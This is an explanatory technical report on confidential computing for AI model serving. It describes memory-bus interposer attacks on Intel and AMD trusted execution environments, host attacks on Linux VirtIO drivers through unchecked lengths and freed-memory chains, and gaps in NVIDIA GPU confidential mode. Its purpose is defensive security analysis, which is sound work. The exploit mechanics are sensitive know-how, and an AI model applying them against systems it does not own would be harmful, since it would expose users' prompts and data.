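| Attack | Equipment | Platforms | What the researchers obtained | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Altered configuration chip | SEV-SNP | A way around the checks on CVM memory | Firmware |
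| Battering RAM | $50 interposer | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to SGX memory; replay of encrypted data | New hardware |
| WireTap | Listening device, up to $1,000 | SGX on third-generation Xeon with DDR4 | SGX attestation keys | New hardware |
| TEE.fail | Listening device, under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys; a signing key from an AMD CVM | New hardware |

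In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* presented a further attack that used software alone, without touching the memory bus, to extract the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Someone who holds that secret could make a compromised machine appear fully patched. Customers rely on attestation to confirm that a machine has its firmware updates, so those updates are a weaker remedy on Milan than they seemed.

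### What a repair would take

SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers ruled out any fix through software or firmware. Intel likewise told Chuang and colleagues that TEE.fail cannot be fixed this way because a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to deterministic encryption and notes that the original SGX resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write.

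Intel suggests using cryptographic integrity mode against aliasing. That mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, but Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that Battering RAM and WireTap were specific to third-generation Xeon. Owners of the affected machines would have to replace them to get the mode. It adds no secrecy, so it does not stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic. Programs can make dictionary attacks less effective by adding fresh random values to their data on each write, but this takes extra memory and requires rewriting the program.

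Better designs exist in simulation. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022) encrypts the tags as they cross the bus, using a counter that processor and memory advance together, so a replayed tag fails the check without a tree. It ran within 1% of the speed of deterministic encryption alone. It would not have stopped TEE.fail when used with deterministic encryption, but it also works with encryption that uses version numbers, where replay protection slowed it by about 3%. It needs new circuits in both the memory chips and the processor. SecScale, by Sunny and colleagues, changes only the processor and protects 512 GB with all three properties, but it reduces performance by 24%. Intel's choice to drop the tree was a reasonable response to the overhead of trees, but it was not the only way to support large memories.

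Until such hardware is on sale, the practical defence is to know where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* considers guarded data centres safer because an attacker has to install the interposer by hand. Some blockchain services now check a server's location or accept only listed processors, according to Chuang and colleagues, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes such assurance for CVMs. Evidence that a server is in a large provider's data centre rules out a hobbyist, but not the provider. TEE.fail requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes, and a provider's staff may have both.

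### Were physical attacks always out of scope?

Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against these attacks. Intel did not issue a formal vulnerability notice for WireTap or Battering RAM, and pointed to its 2021 paper. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks.

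The record supports Intel on server SGX. Four years before anyone published WireTap, Johnson and colleagues listed integrity and freshness as protections that it lacked against hardware attacks. Linux developers also knew about the change. Draft documentation that Dr. Greg (2020) quotes on the kernel mailing list mentions the loss of both properties and adds that an attacker would need an interposer to exploit it. Intel was less clear about secrecy. The 2021 paper marked it as protected, but a footnote limited this to attackers who see each encrypted value only once. By 2026, Intel had changed the entry to "partial".

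Some threat models for confidential computing have included physical attacks, although Keysight writes that they have always excluded them. Gueron assumed an adversary who could read, modify and replay the contents of memory. AMD (2016) listed probing the memory interface among the attacks that its first encryption features defended against. AMD's slides predate SEV-SNP, but a customer who had followed its products since 2016 could easily have missed the change in threat model. The Confidential Computing Consortium still counts simple eavesdropping on the memory wires as in scope, and TEE.fail is a form of eavesdropping.

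A scope statement that excludes physical attacks can be accurate and still leave the customer exposed. Chuang and colleagues found that many services use these processors specifically so that nobody has to trust the operator. The systems they broke include dstack, a toolkit from Phala, the provider whose misconfigured server leaked prompts. When a service's machines could be in anyone's basement, this exclusion removes most of the protection its users thought they had.

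### Ryan Hurst's argument about repurposed technology

Ryan Hurst's broader explanation, on Unmitigated Risk, is that the industry reused security hardware in a setting it wasn't designed for because the hardware was available. In his account, Intel built SGX to protect films and other licensed content on desktop computers, and cloud companies then adopted it for shared servers, where the provider and other tenants are potential attackers. Hurst compares this to banks and websites using text messages to confirm logins, although the phone network was never built to resist login fraud.

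The argument fits attacks through shared caches better than attacks on the memory bus. Hurst is inconsistent about whom the original SGX was meant to resist, describing the machine's owner as the attacker in one passage and as trusted in another. Gueron assumes an adversary who controls the whole machine and its memory, which supports the first description. So does the use of SGX to protect Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, since viewers had the computer at home and a motive to copy the film. The desktop design protected the memory bus better than its successor did, because Intel removed the integrity tree when it changed SGX for the cloud.

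Reuse also doesn't explain why TDX and SEV-SNP failed, since Hurst accepts that their designers had the cloud more clearly in mind. Like server SGX, both gave up protection on the bus to cover more memory. Hurst's main exception is AWS Nitro Enclaves, which Amazon designed for its own cloud. But Nitro customers already trust Amazon, so their trusted boundary includes an Amazon employee with access to the memory bus.

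Hurst's pattern does apply one step later, when the processors are deployed. Intel and AMD designed their server processors for guarded data centres, but blockchain networks and some AI services then used them on machines that anyone might own. The operator of such a machine has physical access to it, and a valid attestation does not show whether someone has physically tampered with the hardware.

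## Making operating systems and drivers distrust the host

Few attackers can attach a device to a server's memory bus, but the host sends data to every confidential virtual machine (CVM) it runs. A virtual machine usually has no network card or disk of its own, so the hypervisor imitates these devices in software, and the guest kernel contains a driver for each one. Linux developers wrote most of those drivers assuming the device would behave correctly, but in a CVM any value a device returns could be an attack.

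### Why drivers trusted virtual devices

VirtIO is an open standard, used by many hypervisors, for virtual network cards, disks and consoles. The hypervisor of an ordinary virtual machine can read and write all of the guest's memory, so a hostile one can overwrite the kernel directly without having to trick a driver. Michael Tsirkin, who maintains Linux's VirtIO code, and Hajnoczi point out in *The VIRTIO Lessons* that drivers therefore gained nothing by distrusting a virtual device. Earlier security work on VirtIO mostly protected the host. According to Red Hat, developers had hardened the popular device programs there against malicious guests.

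A CVM takes away the hypervisor's access to private memory, which leaves messages from devices as one of the main ways to attack the guest. The old assumption that a VirtIO device already controls the kernel had also begun to fail outside confidential computing. Linux gained VDUSE, which lets an ordinary program act as a VirtIO device, and hardware vendors began selling physical VirtIO cards.

### A length field that changes after the check

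Devices move large amounts of data by direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing the guest's memory themselves. They cannot do this with a CVM's private memory, so at startup Linux sets aside a large unencrypted area, shared with the host, for bounce buffers. When the guest sends a packet, the kernel copies it from the driver's private buffer into a bounce buffer, where the device collects it. Incoming packets take the reverse route. The copying happens inside the functions that drivers already call for DMA, so the drivers need no changes, as Tsirkin and Hajnoczi note.

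Suppose a driver has a private buffer of 2,048 bytes. The host's virtual network card puts a packet in shared memory, along with a field giving the packet's length as 1,500 bytes. The driver reads the field and finds that the packet fits. It then reads the field again to tell the copying function how many bytes to move. If the host has changed the length to 60,000 between the two reads, the function writes past the end of the buffer and overwrites the private data that follows. The reads may be only nanoseconds apart, but the hypervisor can pause a virtual machine at any point, so the attack does not depend on lucky timing.

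The driver can avoid this by reading the length once into private memory and using that copy for both the check and the transfer. Bounce buffers protect the packet's contents in the same way, because the kernel copies the packet into private memory and the host cannot change the copy while the driver processes it. But some data has to stay in shared memory because the driver and the device both use it continuously. This includes the descriptors, short records that give the address and length of each buffer. A copied value can still be harmful, so the driver still has to check it.

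The bounce-buffer code had a flaw of this kind. Hetzelt, Radev and colleagues (2021), in *VIA*, found that Linux read the length of an incoming transfer from a VirtIO descriptor in shared memory and copied that many bytes without checking the length. The driver had written the length there, and a normal device only reads it, but a hostile host could change it and overwrite the guest's private memory with any amount of data. Every VirtIO driver in Linux used this code.

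The host can read anything in a bounce buffer, so the guest has to encrypt confidential data before copying it there. The lawyer's prompt can be protected with TLS, the encryption that browsers use for secure websites, and model weights on disk with disk encryption that includes integrity checks. A 2024 presentation at KVM Forum, a virtualization conference, listed as an open question how to protect against a host that restores an old copy of the disk. Encryption cannot protect the data sent to some devices. For example, a guest cannot hide what it writes to a virtual console, because the host displays it.

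### Fifty bugs in 22 drivers

Hetzelt and colleagues built VIA to find out how common such flaws were. VIA is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large amounts of semi-random input and watches for errors. It loads a Linux driver into an ordinary program and replaces the device with a simulation that supplies new values whenever the driver reads from it. They also removed the delays that drivers include for real hardware, which helped VIA run an average of 2,706 times as many tests per second as an earlier tool.

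Tests of 22 drivers from a version of Linux released in late 2020 found 50 bugs in 20 of them. In 24 cases, the driver failed to check an index or length in data it shared with the device. In five others, the driver stored a pointer to private kernel memory where the device could change it. Three of the drivers were for hardware in Google's confidential virtual machines, and each had at least one serious bug.

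The researchers classified 27 of the 50 bugs as serious because they could leak or corrupt the guest's memory. The other 23 would probably only crash or stall the guest, which a hostile host can do anyway.

They turned three of the bugs into working attacks on a machine protected by SEV-ES, the predecessor of AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacker needed access only to QEMU, the host program that imitates the devices. One attack used the unchecked length in the bounce-buffer code. Another replaced a shared pointer with the address of a forged object, which made the kernel run code the attacker chose.

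The third attack combined two drivers. The host gave the VirtIO network driver an impossibly small maximum packet size. The driver failed and freed its memory, but mistakenly reported success. The host then attached a second network card, whose driver filled the freed memory with data from the host. When the host removed the first card, the kernel followed a pointer in that data and ran the attacker's code.

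Hetzelt and colleagues say these attacks apply in theory to SEV-SNP and TDX, but did not test them there. They also turned off Linux's memory address randomization, although they argue that a host could use leaked pointers to work around it. They made two of the attacks reliable by watching for changes in the guest's encrypted memory, which AMD's Zen 5 processors now hide from the hypervisor.

The drivers probably contain more bugs than VIA found. In a three-hour comparison that only loaded and unloaded 11 of the drivers, VIA reached between 1% and 25% of each driver's code. The main study exercised the drivers more thoroughly, but fuzzing cannot show that untested code is safe. By the time of publication, developers had fixed or were fixing nine of the bugs.

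### The 2023 dispute on the kernel mailing list

In *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing* (25 January 2023), Elena Reshetova of Intel asked kernel developers how to review a threat model in which the guest does not trust the hypervisor. Intel had already written a draft, testing tools and a set of patches. Under the plan, developers would harden the drivers that a confidential guest needs, fewer than ten in Intel's setup, and the shared code that discovers devices and handles their interrupts. A filter would block all other drivers.

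Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's most senior maintainers, called this "a very funny threat model" and doubted that SEV and TDX worked at all. His more substantial objection was that Intel was forcing distrust onto PCI, the standard way to connect devices to a computer, which was not designed for it. He argued that if the processor could prove its identity through attestation, devices should too, so that the guest could refuse any device that failed. Linux already let administrators block devices until they had approved them. He also disliked the word "hardening", because the work amounted to fixing bugs in how drivers handled broken hardware, and he wanted to see patches before discussing it further.

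David Alan Gilbert of Red Hat replied that the standards for attesting PCI devices were not ready. Linux could approve devices by their identification numbers, but any device could report any number. Even finished standards might not help with a virtual network card, because the untrusted hypervisor implements the card.

Jörg Rödel (2023) described two ways to deal with a hostile hypervisor. Developers can move its functions into the guest or the hardware, which leaves a smaller interface to attack, or they can harden the interface that remains. Rödel preferred moving functions wherever possible. SEV-ES had already moved the decoding of some instructions into the guest, and interrupt handling was due to follow. But there was little hardware support for moving device emulation, and moving it would hurt performance. Since virtual devices would stay in the hypervisor for the foreseeable future,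 their drivers needed hardening.

The argument then turned to who should do the work. Theodore Ts'o, another veteran maintainer, wrote that companies hoping to profit from confidential computing were breaking an assumption that had worked well for Linux, then calling the results bugs for others to fix. He added that fuzzers produced many reports that mattered little to most users, and that high severity ratings forced companies to update in a hurry. Ts'o suggested compiling a special kernel without the untrusted drivers. Reshetova answered that this kernel would still contain the drivers a guest needs, and that somebody would have to maintain the special configuration for every release.

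Reshetova also explained that drivers blocked by the filter might still run their startup code, but could not read device settings supplied by the host. Tsirkin doubted that all drivers checked whether such a read had failed, and Reshetova agreed to look into it. Daniel Berrangé raised a problem that no driver fix would solve. Cloud machines often take settings from the host when they start, including the key that lets an administrator log in, so a hostile host could substitute its own key.

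On 8 February, Kroah-Hartman described resistance to hostile devices as a new requirement that Linux did not meet "in any way", and stopped following the thread until somebody sent code. Thomas Gleixner, who maintains much of the kernel's code for x86 processors, argued that fixing one value at a time would leave a maze of small patches, and that unrelated changes would almost certainly bring the bugs back. He wanted mechanisms that removed a whole class of attack, such as keeping a private copy of a device's entire configuration.

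Both sides had good arguments. Hardware makers have since adopted device attestation for physical devices, as Kroah-Hartman wanted, but it does not replace the virtual devices that Rödel expected to remain. Ts'o was right that Intel's customers would benefit from work done partly by unpaid or uninterested maintainers. However, Tsirkin was already accepting extra checks in VirtIO because people used it in so many unusual ways.

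Reshetova had agreed with Ts'o that developers needed a common threat model before they could agree on what counted as a bug. Reshetova and Bilbao, then at Intel and AMD, wrote one, which reached its second draft in June 2023 and later entered the kernel's official documentation. It adds a "potentially misbehaving" host to the list of attackers, wording that does not accuse cloud providers of malice. The stated reason for leaving the host outside the boundary is the large amount of software it runs.

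The document gives the guest kernel two aims. It should keep the guest's private memory and registers secret and intact, and it should stop the host from gaining control of the kernel. Malformed device data counts as a threat to the second aim. The document gave confidential computing developers a shared definition of an attack, but it does not discuss defences, assign responsibility for them, or require anyone to fix a particular driver.

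### What the hardening commits show

*Towards (Really) Safe and Fast Confidential I/O* (Lefeuvre, Chisnall and colleagues, 2023) classified the commits, or accepted code changes, that hardened two groups of Linux drivers against a hostile host. One group was for VirtIO, and the other was NetVSC, the driver for Microsoft's virtual network card. Of more than 40 VirtIO commits, 12 reverted or amended earlier hardening, and developers never restored some of the reverted changes. About 35% of the commits added checks, and 23% dealt with races, in which the result depends on the order of events.

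Lefeuvre and colleagues blame the VirtIO standard more than the programmers. Drivers have to keep working with old devices, some of which behave in ways that a new check would reject, and several checks were removed for this reason. The standard is also broad, covering both software devices and physical cards and including at least two formats for the queues that carry data. The driver and the device negotiate many settings in several steps, so a hostile device can send a valid message at the wrong moment.

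Lefeuvre and colleagues also found that hardening slowed the drivers more than necessary. Bounce buffers copy every transfer, even when the driver reads the data only once and the host would gain nothing by changing it. NetVSC's developers turned off some features that had improved performance. Lefeuvre and colleagues conclude that hardening existing interfaces leads to a "dead end" and that confidential computing needs new ones.

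The commit counts do not support such a strong conclusion. The study has no baseline, so it does not show whether developers revise hardening more often than other driver changes. It would also count a typo fix the same as a queue redesign, and a correction can be a sign of careful review. In NetVSC, about 14% of the hardening commits amended earlier ones, half the share in VirtIO. This fits the argument about broad standards, since NetVSC serves a single company's hypervisor, but the numbers are small.

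Tsirkin and Hajnoczi gave a more favourable account later in 2023. The core VirtIO code and many of its drivers now checked all their input, and an Intel document listed five device types as hardened: disk, network, console, file sharing, and direct communication with the host. The list covered only one of the queue formats and excluded an optional kind of descriptor. Interrupts remained a problem because a malicious device can send them before the driver is ready. Patches to prevent this race had failed with some interrupts, and developers still needed a better solution.

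### Raw packets or encrypted streams

Designers can also change which messages cross the boundary. In *Towards (Really) Safe and Fast Confidential I/O*, Lefeuvre and colleagues compare two places to put the network boundary. The host can pass raw packets to the trusted execution environment (TEE), which then needs its own network stack, the software that turns packets into connections. Alternatively, the host can run the stack and pass only streams of TLS-encrypted data.

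With raw packets, the host learns about as much as anyone watching the network, including the size and timing of each message. But the network stack becomes part of the trusted computing base. By one count, Linux's networking code had 136 remotely exploitable vulnerabilities between 2003 and 2022, and the code grows by about 20% with each major version. Encrypted streams keep this code out of the trusted base, but the host also sees when the program accepts a connection and which options it sets.

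The choice often depends on what the team has enclosed. A CVM brings its own kernel and network stack, so it normally exchanges raw packets. Programs that run in SGX with Graphene use the host's network stack, so they exchange streams. Either design can be secure, according to Lefeuvre and colleagues, but TLS has to remain inside the boundary. For the lawyer, at least, a provider that decrypts prompts on an ordinary front-end server has in effect left TLS outside it.

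Lefeuvre and colleagues propose using both boundaries. The TEE would exchange raw packets with the host, and a second, lighter boundary inside the TEE would separate the network stack from the application. The application would not trust the stack and would pass it only encrypted data. An attacker who took over the stack would learn more about the timing of connections, but would need another exploit to reach the prompt.

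| Boundary | Network code that could expose the prompt if compromised | What the host can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw packets | Driver, network stack and TLS | Packet sizes and timing |
| Encrypted streams | TLS and a small interface to the host | The same, plus the timing and options of connection requests |
| Both | TLS and the inner interface | Packet sizes and timing, unless the attacker breaks into the network stack |

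The proposed outer interface would be much simpler than VirtIO. The driver and the host would fix settings such as the maximum packet size when the machine is deployed and never renegotiate them. Each message would make sense without earlier ones. The driver would check regularly for new data instead of waiting for interrupts, which would remove many opportunities for races. Copying would be part of the design, so the driver could skip it where it wasn't needed.

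The interface would also make some checks unnecessary. If a queue has 256 places, the driver can keep only the last eight bits of any position the host supplies. The result is always between 0 and 255, so even a malicious host cannot use it to point the driver outside the queue, and there is no separate bounds check for a programmer to forget.

Lefeuvre and colleagues describe a design, not a finished system, and report no measurements. The inner boundary needs a fast way to isolate parts of a TEE from each other. AMD's privilege levels could provide this, but Ahmad and colleagues measured 7,100 processor cycles per switch for Veil, so switching for every packet would take a lot of processor time on a busy network. This would matter less for the lawyer's chatbot, which exchanges a few kilobytes of text per question. An inference server needs high bandwidth mainly to load the weights, which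 takes about 11 seconds for a 14 GB model at 10 gigabits per second.

The same approach could work for storage, with one boundary at the level of disk blocks and another at the level of files. For drivers that people are unlikely to rewrite, including those for GPUs, Lefeuvre and colleagues suggest isolating the existing driver inside the TEE. Physical devices may instead join the trusted boundary through attestation and an encrypted link. This removes the need for bounce buffers but exposes the guest to flaws in the device.

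### New bugs and a new policy in 2025 and 2026

Recent corrections to the VirtIO network driver support the claim that hardening is error-prone. In July 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-38375* (2025), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, reported that one function did not compare the length of received data with the size of its buffer. In December, OSV's *CVE-2025-40292* (2025) reported that the driver checked the length of large packets incorrectly, because the buffer's size now depended on the maximum packet size negotiated with the device.

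In June, Mei (2026) showed in *virtio-net* that the corrected check was also wrong. It usually allowed 20 bytes more than the buffer could hold, because part of the first memory page was reserved for a header. A malicious device could announce a length that passed the check but exceeded the buffer, making the kernel write past the end of an array. Mei posted a patch that calculates the limit from the space the driver actually offers. The design that Lefeuvre and colleagues proposed, which fixes the packet size at deployment, would have made the second of these three errors much less likely.

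In July 2026, Bommarito (2026) reported another unchecked size in *virtio_net*. The device returns its statistics as a series of records, and the driver used the size given in each record to find the next one. A size of zero would keep the driver on the same record forever, and other wrong values could make it read outside the buffer. Bommarito noted that the flaw matters most for confidential guests. These reports came almost five years after VIA and concern one of the drivers on Intel's list of hardened devices. More people and tools are now looking for such mistakes, so the reports do not show that the code is getting worse.

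The number of tools has also changed how Linux handles the reports. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed clearer rules because automated bug-finders were sending the security team many ordinary bugs. Linus Torvalds merged the new rules on 15 May (*History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst*, 2026). *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel documentation, now states that the kernel assumes its hardware follows the specifications. If a device violates the specifications, developers treat the resulting fault as a regular bug. It counts as a vulnerability only if the driver's documentation says the driver can withstand hostile input.

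This general policy does not mention confidential virtual machines, and it does not fit well with the 2023 guest threat model. A record size of zero is a threat under the 2023 model, but under the general policy it is an ordinary bug unless somebody has documented the VirtIO network driver as hardened. Intel has done so in its own guide, but neither kernel document lists the drivers that qualify.

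Obenour (2026), in *Documentation*, quotes and continues the discussion that preceded the merge. That discussion was mostly about malicious USB devices, but it returned to Ts'o's question about who should pay. Kroah-Hartman wanted groups that care about a stricter threat model to send patches. Obenour asked for a documented way to take on that responsibility, and Willy Tarreau suggested that such groups become co-maintainers of the code. Tarreau also argued that developers tend to fix regular bugs faster than security bugs because they can discuss regular bugs openly. Whether a bug is labeled a security bug may therefore matter little to anyone who installs every kernel update, but a company that installs only security fixes could miss one that its confidential guests need.

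For a company that serves a model, most of the work at this level comes after deployment. Starting takes little effort with a recent kernel that includes only the few drivers the company uses. But each driver fix changes the kernel and therefore its measurement. The service that releases the decryption keys must accept the new measurement and reject the old one, or the host could start the vulnerable version again.

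## Extending the boundary to GPUs and the links between them

A hardened guest kernel still has to pass the lawyer's prompt to a GPU, which lies outside the processor's protection. The GPU is a separate chip with its own memory, connected to the processor by PCIe. Both the prompt and the weights have to be unencrypted in that memory, where the host of an ordinary server can read them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that administrators can reach a GPU's memory and control registers through address windows that the GPU opens over PCIe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list performance counters and debugging features that can dump the memory. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) with an ordinary GPU attached would therefore protect the prompt only until it was sent to the GPU.

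### A TEE in the accelerator, or an accelerator attached to the processor's TEE

One design builds a trusted execution environment (TEE) into the accelerator, the GPU or other chip that runs the AI model. The accelerator decrypts incoming data, keeps it in private memory, encrypts its results, turns off debugging and signs its own attestations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a strict version in which only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. The host's programs then relay data they cannot read, and the host's processor doesn't need a TEE. But the tokenizer, which normally runs on that processor, would have to move to the accelerator.

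NVIDIA chose a looser version with two TEEs. Software in the CVM handles the readable data and encrypts it again for the GPU. Existing programs can run unchanged, but an attacker who breaks into the CVM gets the readable data and full authority to configure the GPU.

The other design attaches an ordinary accelerator to the processor's TEE. The processor or the hypervisor ensures that only the TEE can reach the device, for example by reserving certain processor cores for that purpose. Data crosses the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not consider the arrangement airtight. The accelerator still needs internal isolation and a way to switch off debugging. If the hypervisor enforces the restriction, the customer must also trust whoever controls the hypervisor.

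Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips on machines built on Nitro, its isolation system, and said in 2024 that it planned to extend Nitro's encrypted data path to Trainium2. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on its TPU chips in a sealed environment, which users' devices check by remote attestation. Because each company operates the machines and also designed the chip and the isolation around it, a customer who distrusts the operator has less independent assurance than with an NVIDIA GPU in someone else's data centre.

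NVIDIA's experience suggests that full confidential computing on a GPU needs new hardware. Its Ampere GPUs had a protected memory region for films, and any engine that read from the region could not write outside it. Engineers adapted the region for confidential computing, but it could only keep data secret. It did not hide code or prevent tampering with code or data. Hurst describes a similar origin for SGX, but NVIDIA gave its partial protection a different name, to avoid confusion with full confidential computing, and then changed the hardware. The H100, from the next generation, Hopper, was the first to have the full set of features, although the engineers had asked for them late in the chip's development.

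### How NVIDIA's confidential mode starts and runs

According to Nertney (2026), in *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing*, changing the GPU's confidential computing mode requires a privileged command from the host. The command sets a flag stored on the GPU, which takes effect at the next reset. The customer therefore depends on an untrusted party to turn on the protection, and needs attestation to check whether it is on.

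At reset, a small security processor on the GPU starts first and checks the signature on its own firmware. The NVIDIA driver in the CVM then supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The driver must place this firmware in unprotected memory, where the host could alter it, so the security processor checks NVIDIA's signature before the firmware runs.

In confidential mode, the GPU also restricts what the host can read from it. Gu and colleagues scanned the whole 16 MB register window of an H100 in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, about 8% of the reads returned usable values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and most of the rest returned error codes, but 1,042 still returned usable values. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that operators can manage the hardware, but it does not publish what they do, so outsiders cannot tell whether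 any of the 1,042 reads reveals something about the workload.

Most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot read. Cores computing on data in this region cannot access memory outside it, so programs must move data out through the GPU's copy engines, which encrypt it.

The driver and the GPU System Processor then agree on a shared secret using SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it. Six protect messages to and from the system processor, and six protect commands to SEC2, a security engine on the GPU. Each of the eight copy engines has four of the remaining 32, with separate keys for each transfer direction and for applications and the kernel.

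The next step is attestation, which relies on a unique identity key that NVIDIA burns into every GPU at the factory. The GPU derives a second key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware, and signs its reports with it. The verifier, a program in the CVM or a remote service, checks a chain of five certificates that ends with NVIDIA's. It uses its own copy of the last certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver's copy, and checks with NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate has been revoked. It then compares the report's measurements (up to 64) with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware.

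If everything matches, the verifier or the user marks the GPU as ready. Until then, the driver accepts no work. But NVIDIA (2025) says in its release notes that users can set this marker by hand, and that a GPU in developer mode sets it automatically. Developer mode keeps the encryption but leaves the performance counters readable. Attestation fails in that mode, but a customer who doesn't check it could run a model on such a GPU without any warning.

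The processor has to pass attestation as well as the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the evidence from both chips before the model owner releases a decryption key. A valid report from the GPU cannot make up for a forged one from the processor, and the TEE.fail attack made such forgery possible.

To send the prompt, the driver encrypts it in the CVM's private memory and copies it to a bounce buffer. A copy engine fetches it, checks an integrity tag and decrypts it into the protected region. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each side keeps its own count of messages and feeds the count into the encryption, so the same data encrypts differently each time and a replayed message fails the check. This gives the link to the GPU the freshness, or protection against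 replay, that Intel and AMD gave up for main memory.

### Six data paths, one of them closed to inspection

Gu and colleagues investigated whether everything that crosses PCIe gets this protection. They attached one H100 to a CVM on an AMD server, added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, and dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor's side to learn what a hostile host would see. They identified six paths.

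| Data path | Protection | What a hostile host could still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the system processor | Encrypted contents | Queue positions and sequence numbers, in readable form |
| Memory transfers through the system processor | Encrypted contents | Timing that hints at the size of large transfers |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents | When a fault occurs |
| Shared CPU and GPU address space | Encrypted commands and completion signals, except in the channel that sets up the others | The setup channel's queue and completion signals |
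| Memory wiping | Signed commands | The commands themselves, and the signals that report completion |
| CUDA programs | Unknown | Unknown |

Gu and colleagues did not report finding a readable prompt or weight on the five paths they could examine. The exposed queue positions are the most worrying result. A host might change them to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, although the commands stay encrypted. The signals that report memory wiping are exposed because SEC2 can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt its replies. The researchers showed that these fields are readable and explained how a host might misuse them, but they did not build a working attack on a model. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

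The last row matters most to the lawyer because transfers through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, carry the prompts and the weights. The part of the driver that handles these transfers is closed-source, so the researchers watched its calls to an encryption library. They saw it use the session keys and inferred that it encrypts the data, but they could not confirm that it encrypts everything it should.

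The GPU's firmware is closed too. According to NVIDIA's patents, the SEC2 processor sets up confidential mode and attestation, but NVIDIA engineers said in a talk that a different processor does this. Outsiders cannot determine which is right. Attestation shows the customer that NVIDIA approved the firmware version, but not what the firmware does.

Gu and colleagues trace the leaks to compatibility. Customers' programs run unchanged because NVIDIA kept its existing software, in which each path has its own data format and way of moving data. Developers then had to secure the paths one by one, much as Linux developers had to fix one driver after another. Customers avoid the work of a retrofit, but NVIDIA has to do it, and any mistakes are hard for anyone else to find.

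### Whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory

Sources disagree about what protects data in the memory of a Blackwell GPU, the generation after Hopper. Yin and Wang (2026), of Phala, write in *The Serialized Bridge* that the hardware restricts access to the protected region without encrypting it. They tested the B300, a Blackwell product for large AI servers, and the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for general-purpose servers. Nertney and Mandakolathur, however, mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories".

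NVIDIA's release notes indicate that whether GPU memory traffic is encrypted depends on the product. They state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, but the otherwise almost identical entry for the B200 doesn't mention this. The difference fits how the two are built. The RTX card's memory chips sit beside the GPU on a circuit board, where someone could tap the wires. The B200 and B300 use high-bandwidth memory, which is inside the same package as the GPU. NVIDIA left the H100's high-bandwidth memory unencrypted because common tools for physical attacks cannot reach it.

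Most likely, therefore, the B200 and B300 only restrict access to their memory, while the RTX PRO 6000 also encrypts it. For the B200, this conclusion rests partly on an omission. The remark about keys is weak evidence against it, because the same white paper covers Hopper, whose memory is not encrypted. Yin and Wang are probably right about the B300, although they rely on research into the H100. Their general statement is wrong for the RTX card. Their speed measurements cannot show whether memory is encrypted, because a fast enough encryption engine would barely slow the GPU.

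The difference matters to a model's owner only if an attacker can open the package. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model, and Gu and colleagues think an attempt would probably destroy the chip. The cheap equipment used in TEE.fail taps removable memory modules, which these GPUs don't have.

### From one GPU to a rack

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results while they work on a single prompt. In NVIDIA's servers, this traffic runs over NVLink, a connection much faster than PCIe, and through chips called NVSwitches. Anyone who can read the traffic may learn about the prompt, so the links must either be inside the trusted boundary or carry only encrypted data.

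| Hardware and mode | What one tenant receives | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | One GPU | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Eight GPUs and four switches | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 servers | Up to eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Up to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Encrypted |

At first, a CVM on Hopper could use only one GPU. NVIDIA then added Protected PCIe, which gives one tenant a whole eight-GPU server, even if the tenant needs only two GPUs. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption in this mode to improve performance, so the protection depends on nobody else having access to the server's switches. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. The mode still encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but a tenant who wants new encryption keys has to shut down the CVM and start another.

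Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Software support came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA's white paper described CVMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but that month's release notes allowed only one. By April 2026, Nertney's deployment guide listed several B200s in one CVM as supported.

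Encrypted links allow tenants to share a server. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, the host could divide eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight, using 15 predefined partitions. They ran two confidential tenants at once, each with two GPUs, and each tenant saw only its own GPUs. Within one two-GPU partition, the GPUs exchanged data at 510 GB per second. Two four-GPU tenants also started side by side, but Yin and Wang had to return the server before they could run computations on partitions of four or eight GPUs. NVIDIA has published results for a model with 397 billion parameters on B300s. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 397 GB, more than the 288 GB of memory on a single B300, so that test almost certainly used several GPUs.

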